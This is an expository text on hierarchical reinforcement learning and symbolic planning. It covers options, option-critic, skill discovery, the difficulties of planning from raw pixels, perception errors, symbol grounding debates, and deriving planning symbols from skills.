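Suppose a robot is five steps from a doorway, and the goal is seven steps beyond the doorway. The goal has a value of 1, there are no other rewards, the discount factor is 0.9 per step, and no action fails. With one option for each stretch, the first pass of value iteration gives the doorway a value of 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, and the second gives the robot's starting point a value of 0.9⁵ × 0.48 ≈ 0.28. With single actions, value iteration takes 12 passes to give the starting point the same value, 0.9¹².

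If the models are correct, the agent achieves the value it has calculated. Sutton and colleagues note that methods which simplify the states generally cannot guarantee this. In ABSTRIPS, for example, a coarse plan may send the robot through a locked door because the coarse level leaves out locks. Options skip over time but keep the full description of the state, so a correct model of an option for going through the door would predict that the robot stays where it is when the door is locked.

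The best plan made of options may be worse than the best plan made of single actions. For example, an option for opening doors may not include the unusual push that a jammed door needs. Letting the planner also choose single actions removes this limit but gives it more choices to consider.

### Four rooms

Sutton and colleagues tested the idea in a grid of four rooms, connected by one-cell openings that they called hallways. Each cell is a state, and the actions are up, down, left and right. An action moves the agent in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9. If a wall is in the way, the agent stays in its cell.

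Each room has two exits, so the researchers supplied two options per room, eight in all. Each option can start anywhere in its room, follows a shortest path to one exit while avoiding the other, and stops as soon as the agent leaves the room. The researchers also supplied accurate models of the options.

In the first planning problem, the goal was in a hallway. With single actions, the region with correct values grew by one cell per pass, so most cells still had a value of zero after two passes. With the hallway options, every cell in the two rooms next to the goal had an accurate value after one pass. After two passes, every cell in the grid did, and the agent had a complete and optimal policy. Each pass also took less computation, because a cell had two options with two possible end points each, compared with four actions with four possible outcomes each.

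The first problem suited the options because one of them ended at the goal. In the second, the goal was in the middle of a room, where no hallway option ended, so the planner also needed single actions. The values spread one cell at a time for two passes until they reached a hallway, and then one room at a time. After four passes, they were close to correct everywhere. With single actions alone, only cells within three steps of the goal would have had a value above zero.

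Options also helped an agent that had to learn by trial and error reach the goal much sooner, even on its first attempt. However, when the goal was in the middle of a room, an agent restricted to hallway options did worse in the long run, because it found the goal only by chance while moving between hallways.

Sutton and colleagues warn that options do not always reduce computation. They cite a result by Hauskrecht and colleagues that extra options can slow value iteration if the initial values are too optimistic. Too many multi-step actions can also make planning take more computation, a problem already known from symbolic planning.

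### What the designer has to supply

Several groups developed hierarchical reinforcement learning in the 1990s. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field, compare options with three other frameworks. They differ in how much of the hierarchy a person has to design:

| Framework | Supplied by the designer | Learned by the agent |
|---|---|---|
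| Feudal reinforcement learning (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) | Levels of "managers" and "workers", with a less detailed view of the state for the managers | Which subgoals to set and how to reach them |
| Hierarchies of abstract machines (Parr and Russell, 1997) | Partial programs that leave some decisions open | What to do at the open decisions |
| MAXQ (Dietterich, 1998) | A hierarchy of subtasks | A policy and values for each subtask |
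| Options (1999) | Finished options, or a subgoal for each option | When to use each option and, if only the subgoal is given, how to reach it |

In feudal learning, a manager sets a subgoal for a worker and rewards the worker for reaching it, whether or not this brings any reward from the environment. The worker can therefore learn to reach a doorway even if the manager was wrong to send it there.

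Of the four, abstract machines are closest to HTN methods because they restrict the order of activities. A program might require the robot to carry an object to a door after picking it up, but let it learn which object to pick up. The robot finds the best policy that the program allows.

MAXQ splits the value of choosing a subtask into the reward earned during the subtask and the reward expected afterwards in the parent task. This allows each subtask to use only part of the state. For instance, the value of walking to the door need not depend on the position of a box at the other end of the building.

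Sutton and colleagues also showed how an agent can learn the hallway options itself. They assigned a value of 1 to reaching the target hallway and 0 to leaving the room any other way, and the agent learned a suitable policy from random movements. They assumed the hallways were given as subgoals and did not address how to choose subgoals.

### Options do not need predicates

An option resembles a STRIPS operator in some ways. Its initiation set corresponds to the precondition, its transition model to the add and delete lists, and its policy to the action routine that drove Shakey's motors.

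However, *I*, *π* and *β* are only functions of the state. The definition does not require the state to consist of facts about named objects. In the four-rooms grid the state is a cell, but it could also be an array of pixel values. A neural network can take an image and return the probability of each action and of stopping.

The options framework requires the process to be Markov, which means the state must contain everything relevant to what happens next. A single picture often does not. A still image of a ball does not show which way it is moving, and a camera in Room 2 does not show a box in Room 1. Programs can partly make up for this by using several recent pictures or some form of memory.

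Doing without predicates also has drawbacks. `PushThru(b, d, r1, r2)` applies to any box and any door, but a basic option has no parameters, so the agent needs a separate option for each box or a policy that takes the desired result as an additional input. An option model gives probabilities for whole states, so a planner has no add lists to search for a missing fact such as `InRoom(box1, room2)`.

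### Learning options from Atari screens

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) showed in *The Option-Critic Architecture* that an agent could learn options from pixels without being given any subgoals. They tested their system on Atari 2600 video games. A neural network compressed the last four screen images into 512 numbers, from which it calculated each option's value, action probabilities and probability of stopping. The researchers specified only the number of options, eight.

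The system adjusts all these parts to increase the reward in the game. To decide whether an option should stop in a state, it calculates the option's advantage:

*A*(*s*, *o*) = *Q*(*s*, *o*) − *V*(*s*).

Here *Q*(*s*, *o*) is the value of continuing with option *o*, and *V*(*s*) is the value of choosing again. The system raises the probability of stopping when the advantage is negative, because the agent would do better to switch, and lowers that probability when the advantage is positive.

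Option-critic learned to play all four games in the test. It scored higher than the original DQN, a well-known system that chose single actions, in Asterisk, Seaquest and Zaxxon, but not in Ms. Pacman. Although these scores are now only of historical interest, they showed early on that neither the policy nor the termination condition of an option has to contain symbols. In a version of Seaquest with only two options, one option specialised in moving up and the other in moving down.

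Bacon and colleagues also tested their option-critic agent in the four rooms. They kept the goal in one doorway for 1,000 episodes, then moved it to a random place in the lower right room. The option-critic agent recovered faster than agents that used single actions. Its options tended to stop near doorways, although nobody had programmed it to treat doorways as useful.

A known weakness of the method is that learned options tend to shrink until they last only one step. Single actions are enough for an optimal policy, so the reward does not favor longer options. The advantage formula also pushes options to become shorter. If the agent always switches to the best available option, *V* is the value of that option, so the advantage of the current one can never be above zero and learning can only make stopping more likely.

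Bacon and colleagues countered this by adding 0.01 to the advantage. If the current option is worth 4.995 and the best one 5.000, the advantage rises from −0.005 to +0.005, and the option continues. Harb and colleagues later justified such a term as a deliberation cost. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes the term as how much better another option must be to replace the current one.

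Sometimes the opposite failure occurs, and a single option runs through every episode, so the agent has an ordinary policy and no hierarchy. Klissarov and colleagues point out that the right deliberation cost for an environment is hard to know in advance, and they still list the degeneration of options as an open problem.

### How agents find options now

According to Klissarov and colleagues, it is still unclear what makes a set of options good. Researchers have proposed many criteria, and the resulting methods are hard to compare because they are often designed for different aims.

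One family of methods looks for bottlenecks such as doorways. The program builds a graph with a node for each state and an edge between states one action apart, then searches for nodes that lie on many shortest paths. This works well in a small grid but is difficult with large or continuous sets of states. Two visits to the same doorway rarely produce identical camera images, so a graph with a node for every image would contain almost no repeated states.

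Spectral methods train a neural network instead of building the graph. The network learns a function *f* that assigns similar numbers to observations that occur close together in time. Rewarding an option with *f*(*s′*) − *f*(*s*) trains it to move in the direction in which *f* increases. Different functions give different directions. Researchers have used this approach in Atari games and three-dimensional navigation.

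Skill chaining works backwards from a goal. The agent first learns an option that reaches the goal, along with a classifier for the states from which that option usually succeeds. Those states become the target of the next option, and the agent repeats this until the chain includes the starting point. STRIPS similarly turned the preconditions of `PushThru` into a subgoal, but in skill chaining the precondition is a learned classifier. The agent has to reach the goal at least once before it can begin the chain, either by exploring or with the help of a demonstration.

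Learning all the parts of an option at once can make them unstable. When an option fails in some state, the initiation classifier's estimate of success there drops, so the agent tries the option there less often. The option's policy then gets less practice in the states where it needs to improve. Without a correction, the option's initiation set can keep shrinking.

Searching for options can also take more experience and computation than learning the task without a hierarchy. The search is more likely to be worthwhile if the agent can reuse the options in many long tasks with a common structure. Agents can avoid some of this effort by starting from recorded data or by having a language model propose subgoals or write reward functions. Even so, Klissarov and colleagues call option discovery the core open question of the field.

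### Do options depend on a task's reward?

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) objects that hierarchical reinforcement learning with options or skills requires task-specific rewards or a distribution of tasks. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) similarly say that hierarchical methods with a learned model of the environment learn task-specific policies from reward. Both papers instead plan from images, using learned models that predict over several timescales.

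The objection applies to option-critic, which learns everything from the game's reward, and to the managers in modern feudal systems. If rewards are rare, a manager may learn to set poor subgoals, and its workers then learn little of use.

But an agent can also learn options before it has a task. In a method called DIAYN (short for "Diversity Is All You Need"), the agent picks a skill number *z* at random and acts for a while with that number as an additional input. A second network tries to guess the number from the states the agent visits. The agent's reward is

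log *q*(*z* | *s*) − log *p*(*z*),

where *q* is the probability the second network gives to the correct number and *p* is the probability of having picked it. With eight equally likely skills, a pure guess earns 0 and a certain, correct identification earns log 8, or about 2.1. The skills therefore become easier to tell apart, without any reward from the environment.

Skills can differ from one another without being useful. In their survey, Klissarov and colleagues report that such skills often cover only a small area and may not transfer to places the agent has not visited. Some later methods reward larger movements or changes that are harder to bring about, which has led agents to learn to manipulate objects. The survey also discusses a 2023 study by Sutton and others, which found that options were much more effective for planning when they took the task's reward into account.

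In many reward-free methods, the agent still needs a task's reward later to learn when to use each skill. The DADS method can avoid this second round of learning. It favours skills whose effects are predictable and differ from one another, and it learns a model of those effects at the same time. A planner can then use the model to combine the skills for a new task.

### Predicting where an option will end

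An agent can act with options without predicting any images. When an option ends, an option-critic agent receives the next screen, compares the learned values of its options and chooses one. To plan, it would have to predict where the first option will end, whether a second option would be useful there, and where that one would end. This requires a transition model over states the agent has not reached yet.

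In the four-rooms grid, the transition model is a small table in which most rows have only two nonzero entries, one for each exit from the room. Sutton and colleagues showed that an agent can fill in such a table from experience. It learns faster if it uses every step to update all the options that would have chosen the same action, rather than waiting for one option to end. But a table is useful only if the agent encounters the same states repeatedly, which rarely happens with camera images.

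Options reduce the number of predictions needed to look far ahead. Predicting 100 steps ahead takes 100 applications of a one-step model, and each can add an error. With options that last ten steps, it takes ten. Each of these predictions is harder, however, and Klissarov and colleagues note that learned option models can still become biased over long periods.

A model that works directly with images has thousands of numbers as both input and output. A simple approach is to predict the average end state, but this can go wrong when an option has several possible outcomes. If a robot ends up at the left door half the time and at the right door otherwise, the average picture shows a faint robot at each door, and the average position may be inside the wall between them. The average is sufficient if the value is a linear function of the state. Otherwise, the errors grow as the planner chains options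 together.

An agent can also learn a generative model that samples possible end states. The planner can follow each sample separately, so it does not have to blur two doors into one position. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026) describes its method as planning over options that stop after a random number of steps, using search at test time instead of a learned high-level policy. Klissarov and colleagues consider planning with samples less suitable than symbolic planning for long problems with many possible combinations.

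A third approach groups the states where options end into abstract states. In some cases, a program can derive symbols from the options and write the result in PDDL, which lets a classical planner search for long sequences of options. But the grouping discards information about exactly where within an abstract state an option ends, so the planner may choose a worse plan.

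## Where the planner's operations fail on pixels

An agent can start, follow and stop an option using only camera images, but STRIPS, ABSTRIPS and SHOP2 need a list of facts, which they read or edit at every step of their search. Suppose the robot in Room 2 still has to fetch `box1` from Room 1 through `door1`, but the planner receives a 64 × 64 colour picture instead of the list. Some of its operations then have no input they can use, and others still run but return useless results.

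### Comparing, testing and changing states

Many planners record the states they have visited to avoid exploring the same one twice. With symbols, a planner can compare states exactly, because two states are the same if they contain the same facts. If the robot goes through the door and comes back, the planner detects that the robot has returned to the start. But two photographs taken from the same spot almost never match exactly, because the sensor adds a little noise. Even if each of the 12,288 values had a 99.9 per cent chance of repeating, the whole picture would match only about once in 220,000 attempts.

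A planner that compares images can also mistake two different states for the same one. Bandres, Bonet and Geffner (2018), in *Planning with Pixels in (Almost) Real Time*, point out that different internal states of a video game can produce the same screen. Likewise, a camera facing a wall in Room 2 takes the same picture wherever the box is.

A symbolic planner tests a precondition by looking it up in a list of facts. If doors can be closed, for example, `GoThru` requires `DoorOpen(door1)` to be in the list. No single number in a picture records whether the door is open, so the planner needs a classifier, a function that takes a picture and returns true or false. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard et al., 2025) defines a predicate as a name, parameters and a classifier, whereas an ordinary PDDL file gives only the predicate's name and parameters.

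A camera cannot photograph the state after `GoThru` until the robot has moved, so even a perfect classifier has no picture of that state to test during planning. In symbolic planning, the add and delete lists supply the state, so a program has to read only the first picture before planning begins. If the states are pictures, the planner also has to predict the next picture.

Add and delete lists are a poor way to make this prediction. They assume that everything an operator does not mention stays the same, but when the robot drives through a door, its camera moves too and nearly every pixel value changes. A fixed camera on the ceiling would keep most of the picture the same, but the changes would still depend on where the box stood, how the light fell on it and what the floor underneath looked like. The symbolic operator `PushThru` covers all these cases by deleting two facts and adding two.

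### Goals and distances

A goal picture fixes details that `InRoom(box1, room2)` leaves open, such as where the robot ends up. The planner could accept any picture close enough to the goal picture, but counting the pixels that differ is a bad measure of closeness. Suppose a ceiling camera shows both rooms, the robot covers 400 pixels and the box covers 40. The goal picture shows the robot and the box in Room 2. If the box is in the right place and the robot is somewhere else, 800 pixels differ, 400 where the robot should be and 400 where it is. If the robot is in the right place and the box is still in Room 1, only 80 pixels differ, so this picture counts as closer to the goal even though the task has failed.

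Planners for large problems also use a heuristic, an estimate of how far each state is from the goal. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) credits heuristics that work in any domain with letting planners find plans of more than 1,000 steps. A common heuristic ignores the delete lists and counts the steps needed to solve this easier problem. In the example, `GoThru` adds the fact that the robot is in Room 1 and `PushThru` then adds the goal, so the estimate is two steps, which is correct.

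The planner computes this estimate from the operators alone, without any experience of boxes or doors. It can't do this with a routine that only returns the next picture, because such a routine has no delete lists to ignore. Counting differing pixels would again mislead, because the correct first step takes the robot out of Room 2 and makes the picture less like the goal.

### Lasting objects and hidden ones

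SHOP2 binds the variables in `fetch-first` to names such as `box1` and `door1`. Each name has to refer to the same thing throughout the plan, since the box the robot pushes at the end must be the one it went to fetch.

A program can divide a picture into regions, but it gets new regions from every picture and has to work out which ones show the same object. If Room 1 contains two identical boxes and somebody swaps them while the robot is looking away, the robot cannot tell from their appearance which is which. Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025) had this problem with identical household objects in *ViPlan*, a set of test tasks for planning from images, so they drew frames around the duplicates with labels such as "book_1" and "book_2".

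Hidden objects cause more trouble. In the example, the robot starts in Room 2 and the box is in Room 1, so the robot's first picture does not show the box. Symbolic planners, including SHOP2, normally treat missing facts as false (the closed-world assumption). If a perception program lists only what is visible, `InRoom(box1, room1)` is missing. The planner then can never apply `PushThru` to the box, and it reports that no plan exists.

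A better classifier would not help, because the picture does not contain the information. The robot needs a memory of the other room, a way to record that something is unknown, or a plan for going to look. Shakey had a typed-in floor plan, and its model listed the contents of one room as unknown. Merler and colleagues used the simulator to fill in the facts about hidden objects in their simulated household tasks. They note that extending PDDL to unobserved facts is otherwise difficult.

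### Treating every bit as a fact

A digital picture is already discrete, however, which suggests a way to avoid perception. A 64 × 64 colour picture has 12,288 values of eight bits each, or 98,304 bits. Each bit could be a proposition that is true if the bit is 1, and the picture would then be a list of facts in the planner's format.

Asai and Fukunaga acknowledge that pixel values trivially give propositions, as does a hash (a short code computed from the image). But they object that two similar pictures of the same situation should have the same symbols, and that the symbols should also be able to describe situations the program has not seen. Raw pixel values and hashes meet neither requirement.

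STRIPS allows a proposition for each bit of a picture. For any action with a predictable result, somebody could write one operator per picture, with all 98,304 bits in the precondition and the changed bits in the add and delete lists. (STRIPS preconditions list only true facts, so each bit would need a second proposition stating that it is 0.) But each action would then need an operator for every possible picture, and the number of possible pictures has almost 30,000 digits. A useful operator has to cover many situations with a short precondition.

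A precondition over bits is a list of bits that must have certain values. `DoorOpen(door1)` does not correspond to any short list, because the same open door can produce very different bits. Brightening every value in the picture by one level out of 256 is hardly visible to a person, but it changes an average of about two of the eight bits in each value, or roughly 24,000 bits in the whole picture. Going from 127 to 128 changes all eight, from 01111111 to 10000000.

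A precondition that represents "the door is open" by fixing 20 bits of the image would exclude many pictures of open doors and allow countless pictures of closed doors or no door. Fixing more bits excludes more of the pictures without an open door, but also more of the pictures with one, until only a single picture satisfies the precondition.

Camera movements have a similar effect. If the picture covers 60 degrees, each of its 64 columns covers about one degree, so turning the camera by one degree shifts the image by about one column. In a scene with a lot of texture, this changes most of the 12,288 values. Where the new value is unrelated to the old one, about half of its bits change. `InRoom(box1, room1)` stays the same however far the camera turns. Shakey's landmark routine determined the robot's heading to within 5 degrees, or about five columns in this picture.

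Some extensions of PDDL would help a little. With conditional effects, where a change depends on other facts, rules could describe a small turn by copying every bit from the neighbouring column, but they could not fill the column that comes into view at the edge. Somebody could also define `DoorOpen` as an enormous logical formula over the bits, for instance by writing out the calculations of a neural network that recognises open doors. The network would then do the perception, and the planner would again reason with an ordinary predicate.

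Pixels can work well as facts if each one already stands for something. In *Learning to Plan from Raw Data in Grid-based Games*, Dittadi, Bolander and Winther (2018) used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid, and drew each cell as a single pixel whose value shows whether the cell contains a wall, a box or the player.

The researchers trained one neural network for each of the four moves to predict the changes in the 5 × 5 pixels around the player, and likened these changes to add and delete lists. After fewer than 100,000 steps on one level, the networks were accurate enough for a standard search program to solve new levels. The researchers supplied the player's position and a test for the goal, and did not try to learn a heuristic. In another experiment with larger, noisy pictures, every prediction differed from the observed picture, so they had to drop a training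 technique that concentrated on the moves the networks had predicted wrongly.

### When a perception program misreads a fact

In practice, it makes more sense to leave the planner unchanged and have a perception program turn the picture into facts. But the program will make mistakes, and even small error rates compound over many facts. If it reads 100 facts, gets each one right 99 per cent of the time and makes its errors independently, the chance that the whole state is correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Shakey's experiments began with 170 statements, for which the chance would be about 18 per cent. To get all 100 facts right 95 per cent of the time, the program could misread only about one fact in 2,000.

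Many of these errors do not matter, because the first kernel of the two-step plan contains only four facts. The program would read all four correctly 96 per cent of the time. Errors in other facts are harmless unless they imply a route or shortcut that does not exist. The table shows some errors in the version of the problem where the door can be closed.

| Real situation | What the program reads | Result |
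|---|---|---|
| A lamp is off | The lamp is on | None, because the plan does not use the lamp |
| The door is open | The door is closed | A wasted step, or a failed action if `Open` requires a closed door |
| The door is closed | The door is open | The plan omits `Open(door1)` and the robot stops at the door |
| The box is in Room 1 | The box is not in any room | The planner finds no plan |
| The box is in Room 1 | The box is in Room 2 | The goal seems to be true already, so the plan is empty |

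In the last two cases the robot does not move, so it gets no failed action that could reveal the error.

Merler and colleagues tested a remedy that resembles Shakey's PLANEX. A vision-language model first reads all the facts from a picture, and a classical planner makes a plan. The model answers yes-or-no questions about each action's preconditions before the action and about its expected effects afterwards. If an answer differs from what the operators predict, the model reads the whole state again and the planner replans.

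Reading each fact several times helps a lot if the errors are independent. With three readings and a majority vote, accuracy on each fact rises from 99 to 99.97 per cent, and the chance of getting all 100 facts right rises from 37 to 97 per cent. However, a shadow that looks like a gap beside the door will probably look the same in the next picture. Merler and colleagues ran their models without randomness, so repeating a question about an unchanged picture should repeat any wrong answer. A picture from another angle is more likely to help.

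Errors about preconditions could make a task unrecoverable in two ways. In one case, a model's output wrongly indicated that a block had another block on top of it, so the planner rejected a valid move and found no plan. In another, a model misclassified an open window as closed, so the planner selected the impossible action of opening it. Such an error can make the planner attempt the same action repeatedly. Giving the model information about earlier failed attempts made little difference.

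In the household tasks, even the strongest models were less than 90 per cent accurate on whether something was open, within reach or next to something else. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged "open" correctly only 53 to 59 per cent of the time. A task could require up to 120 readings. If each were independent and 90 per cent accurate, all 120 would be correct about three times in a million. The main models tested still solved about 5 per cent of the household tasks with this method, presumably because many tasks needed fewer readings and some errors were harmless or corrected later. These models date from 2025, so their accuracy is weak evidence of what current models can do.

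### Planners that search Atari screens

Some planners seem to need neither predicates nor a perception program. IW(1), a width-based algorithm from classical planning, keeps a state only if it makes some fact true for the first time in the search. The number of states it expands is therefore limited by the number of facts, not the number of their combinations.

Bandres and colleagues applied the idea to Atari 2600 video games by replacing the facts with yes-or-no features of the screen, which they divided into 224 tiles. A basic feature is true if a particular tile contains a particular colour. Other features record that two colours occur at a certain distance from each other, either on the same screen or on two successive ones. Other researchers had designed these features, 20,598,848 in all, for a learning program. Bandres and colleagues note that individual pixel values would also work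 in principle, but that features with more meaningful structure normally give better results.

Their best version scored at least as high as a human player in 25 of 49 games with half a second per decision, and in 37 with 32 seconds. *Planning from Pixels in Atari with Learned Symbolic Representations* (Dittadi, Drachmann and Bolander, 2020) replaced the hand-designed features with 4,500 learned ones. Its planner beat the human score in 25 games and had the best score of three width-based planners in 39 of 55. *Deep Policies for Width-Based Planning in Pixel Domains* (2019) used a neural network both to guide the search and to supply the features. These scores are now mainly of historical interest.

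O'Toole, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *Width-based Lookaheads with Learnt Base Policies and Heuristics Over the Atari-2600 Benchmark*, came closest to using raw pixels as propositions. They reduced the screen to 84 × 84 grey pixels and used one feature for each possible grey level of each pixel, about 1.8 million features. They compared their best planner with seven others across 53 games, and it had the higher average score in 70 per cent of the comparisons.

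That planner also used neural networks to choose promising actions and estimate future rewards, and the networks probably contributed more than the pixel features. Planners with the pixel features but no networks won only 25 to 28 per cent of their comparisons. A version that had the networks but never discarded a state for lack of new features won 61 per cent. The pixel features also helped, since the full planner beat this version in 35 of the 53 games.

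One planner in the comparison, π-HIW, was hierarchical. Its upper level used a coarse, shrunken version of the screen, and its lower level used features from a neural network. In 30 of the 53 games, it scored higher than the single-level planner it was built on.

All these planners depend on a simulator. For any action, the game program returns the next screen and the points earned, and the planner can go back and try a different action. It therefore needs no preconditions or add and delete lists, and points take the place of a goal. The planner uses the features only to check whether one of them is new. The equivalent for the box problem would be a program that calculates what happens when the robot pushes the box, which must already contain the positions of the robot, the box and the walls. Dittadi and colleagues point out that people play without a simulator, so human scores are not directly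 comparable with the planner's.

The Atari screens also have no sensor noise. With a real camera, almost every picture would contain some pixel value that was new at that position, so the planner could discard hardly any states. The Atari planners show that a classical planning algorithm can search through images, but only after somebody has supplied a simulator in place of the operators.

### What each method needs

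The table shows which operations require symbols in the standard form of each method.

| Operation | ABSTRIPS | HTN planning | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a visited state | Symbols, if the planner checks for repeats | Symbols, if the planner checks for repeats | No symbols, but learning requires a way to treat similar pictures alike |
| Testing whether a step can start | Symbols, in the operators' preconditions | Symbols, in the preconditions of operators and methods | No symbols; a classifier can test the picture |
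| Predicting the result | Symbols, in the add and delete lists | Symbols, in the add and delete lists | No symbols, but planning requires a learned model of pictures or vectors |
| Testing for success | Symbols, in the goal | Symbols, to name the tasks that remain and any goal facts | No symbols; the agent uses rewards or a termination condition |
| Estimating the distance to the goal | Symbols, in the goal and the operators | Symbols, if the planner uses a heuristic | No symbols; the agent can learn values |
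| Referring to a lasting object | Symbols, as object names | Symbols, as object names bound to variables | Not part of a basic option |
| Dealing with hidden objects | Symbols; unlisted facts count as false | Symbols; unlisted facts count as false | No symbols, but the state must include everything relevant, for example through memory |
| Forming the coarse level | Symbols, as ranked preconditions | Symbols, as tasks and methods | No symbols; each option covers several steps |

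For ABSTRIPS and HTN planning, the main obstacle is therefore the lack of a component that turns pictures into facts, keeps track of which object is which and remembers what is out of sight. This component can be separate from the planner, as Shakey's vision routines were. Writing operators over raw bits instead is possible in principle but would take far too much computation. The only strictly impossible task in the example is finding the hidden box from a picture that does not show it, and options have the same limit.

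## What symbols must capture for a plan to work

Before a program can turn pictures into facts for a planner, someone has to decide which facts it should look for. Facts such as `InRoom` and `DoorOpen` seem obvious to a person, but nothing in a picture shows that they are the right ones. Around 1990, two critics argued that symbolic AI had neglected this problem.

### Symbols defined by other symbols

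Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a program could mean anything to the program itself. The argument has four steps:

1. A symbol system combines tokens by rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. STRIPS, for example, matches the text of a precondition against the text of a fact.
2. People can interpret the tokens, but the interpretation is in their heads, just as the words in a book have meaning only for a reader.
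3. Defining a symbol by means of other symbols only adds more tokens of the same kind.
4. Some symbols must therefore get their meaning from something that is not a symbol.

Harnad compared the situation to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. An adult might manage it by drawing on a first language and experience of the world, as cryptologists sometimes do with dead languages. Someone with no first language would go from one meaningless entry to another forever.

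According to Harnad, the standard reply from Jerry Fodor and other defenders of symbolic theories is that symbols get their meaning when the system is connected to the world in the right way. Harnad objected that this greatly understates the task, because picking out the things that symbols refer to is nearly the whole problem of cognition. Harnad proposed building symbols from the bottom up, with learned detectors that keep only the features that distinguish horses, for example, from everything a viewer might mistake for a horse. The names of categories learned this way would be the elementary symbols, and other symbols could combine them.

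Harnad wanted a theory of the mind, but a planner can work without understanding anything. Its plans succeed if its list of facts includes `DoorOpen(door1)` only when the robot can get through the door. For planning, the symbol grounding problem is therefore the practical question of which situations each symbol should cover.

### Robots without a world model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought symbolic planners had left out the hard part of intelligence. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he pointed out that a symbolic reasoner depends on a perception system for its symbols. The symbols it needs depend on the task. In a classic planning problem, a monkey uses a box to reach some bananas, and the description lists boxes, bananas and what is above what. To decide whether the bananas are rotten, the monkey would need a different description. So no vision system could deliver one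 description that suits every purpose. Planning researchers entered the facts by hand and assumed that vision researchers would one day supply them in the same format.

Brooks also argued from evolution that reasoning may be fairly simple once the abilities to move and sense exist. By his dates, single cells appeared 3.5 billion years ago and insects 450 million years ago, while people have been writing for less than 5,000 years, so moving and sensing took most of evolutionary history to develop. He concluded that a robot should keep consulting its sensors instead of a stored description, because "the world is its own best model".

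Brooks's robots ran on a stack of simple behaviours, which he called the subsumption architecture. In *Intelligence without representation*, Brooks (1991) wrote that each layer connects perception to action directly, with no central system. In the robot Allen, the lowest layer moved the robot away from obstacles that its sonar detected, the second made it wander, and the third steered it towards distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones.

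The robot Herbert wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. A laser system steered it until its arm was in front of a can. The arm started to move when its sensors showed that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something interrupted a beam between its fingers. These behaviours did not send each other messages. If somebody placed a can in the hand, Herbert grasped it and pulled back its arm as usual. Genghis, a six-legged robot, walked over rough ground and followed people by their body heat without a central record of where its legs were.

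Brooks acknowledged that defenders of symbols could use the evolutionary argument for their own side. They could argue that evolution sped up once symbols appeared, so symbols may be the key invention, and researchers could start with them. Brooks replied that mobile robots using symbols performed worse than his own, and that symbols designed without regard to a robot's sensors and motors would not fit them. The dates are not enough to decide which side is right. Reasoning could hardly have evolved before there were animals to do it, so we can infer little about its difficulty from its late arrival.

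Another common objection was that robots like Herbert could not do some more demanding task. Brooks answered that nobody complains when a medical expert system cannot climb mountains. But he admitted that both sides were relying on hope, since planners reasoned well only in very simple worlds, while his robots did only simple things in a messy one. He also listed getting more than a dozen behaviours to cooperate as an unsolved problem.

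The gap seems to have been narrower than the debate implied, judging by Toto, one of his own robots. Toto assigned a separate behaviour to each landmark it found and linked the behaviours of neighbouring landmarks. When someone pressed a button to choose a destination, activation spread through the links from the destination's behaviour and guided the robot there. Toto had no central map, but the spreading activation did much the same job as searching one.

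### Deriving symbols from skills

*From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) offers an answer to Brooks's complaint that symbols do not fit a robot's sensors and motors. It assumes that the robot already has a set of skills, such as opening a cupboard, and derives the symbols needed to plan with them. Each skill is an option, with its own starting conditions, policy and stopping rule.

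They define a symbol as a name for a set of states, together with a test of whether a given state belongs to the set. A state here is a list of measurements, not a list of facts. For a skill *o*, three sets matter:

- The **start set** *I*(*o*) contains the states in which the skill can run. Its name serves as the skill's precondition.
- The **image** Im(*X*, *o*) contains every state in which the robot might end up if it runs the skill from somewhere in the set *X*.
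- The **effect set** is the image of the whole start set, so it contains every state in which the skill can ever end.

Suppose the robot is somewhere in a set of states *Z* and plans to use skill *o*₁ and then *o*₂. The plan is certain to be executable if and only if

*Z* ⊆ *I*(*o*₁) and Im(*Z*, *o*₁) ⊆ *I*(*o*₂).

The first condition means that the robot can run *o*₁ from any state in *Z*. The second means that it can run *o*₂ from any state *o*₁ leaves it in. For a longer plan, the planner repeats the check at each step. It can treat the goal as a final skill that does nothing and can run only in goal states.

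Konidaris and colleagues proved that start sets and images are sufficient to judge any plan built from the skills. Both are also necessary. The conditions hold if and only if the plan is executable, so any other correct test must express them in some form.

The theorem does not guarantee a short list of symbols. If a skill sends every starting state to its own unrelated end state, its image has no simple description. The effect set can replace the image only if the starting point makes no difference to what the robot can do next. A skill for walking through whichever door the robot is facing fails this condition because the doors lead to different rooms, but splitting it into one skill per door produces skills that meet it.

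### Two skills and a box

In the running example, the robot starts in Room 2 and has to push the box out of Room 1. Suppose its two skills work as follows, with all distances measured from the door and the robot able to drive around the box:

| Skill | Where it can start | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| `GoThru` | Robot 0–5 m into Room 2 | Robot 2.8–3.2 m into Room 1, box unmoved |
| `PushThru` | Robot 2.5–3.5 m into Room 1, box 1.8–2.2 m into Room 1 | Robot 0.4–0.6 m into Room 2, box 0.9–1.1 m into Room 2 |

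At first, the robot is 2–4 m into Room 2 and the box is 1.9–2.1 m into Room 1. The robot's range lies within 0–5 m, so `GoThru` can start. `GoThru` leaves the robot 2.8–3.2 m into Room 1 and the box where it was. Both ranges lie within the start set of `PushThru`, which puts the box in Room 2, so the plan is certain to work.

If `GoThru` were less precise and left the robot anywhere between 2.3 and 3.2 m, its end range would overlap the start set of `PushThru` but no longer lie entirely inside it. The robot might stop at 2.4 m and be unable to push, so the planner would reject the plan.

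The hand-written predicates fail this test. `InRoom(box1, room1)` is also true when the box is 4 m into the room, where `PushThru` cannot start. These skills need a symbol for "the box is about 2 m from the door". A robot whose pushing skill worked from anywhere in the room could use `InRoom`. Brooks had argued that the right description depends on the task, and here it depends on the skills as well. Konidaris and colleagues give the example of two robots in the same room. One drives to the middle of a wall and needs symbols for walls, while the other follows walls into corners and needs symbols for corners.

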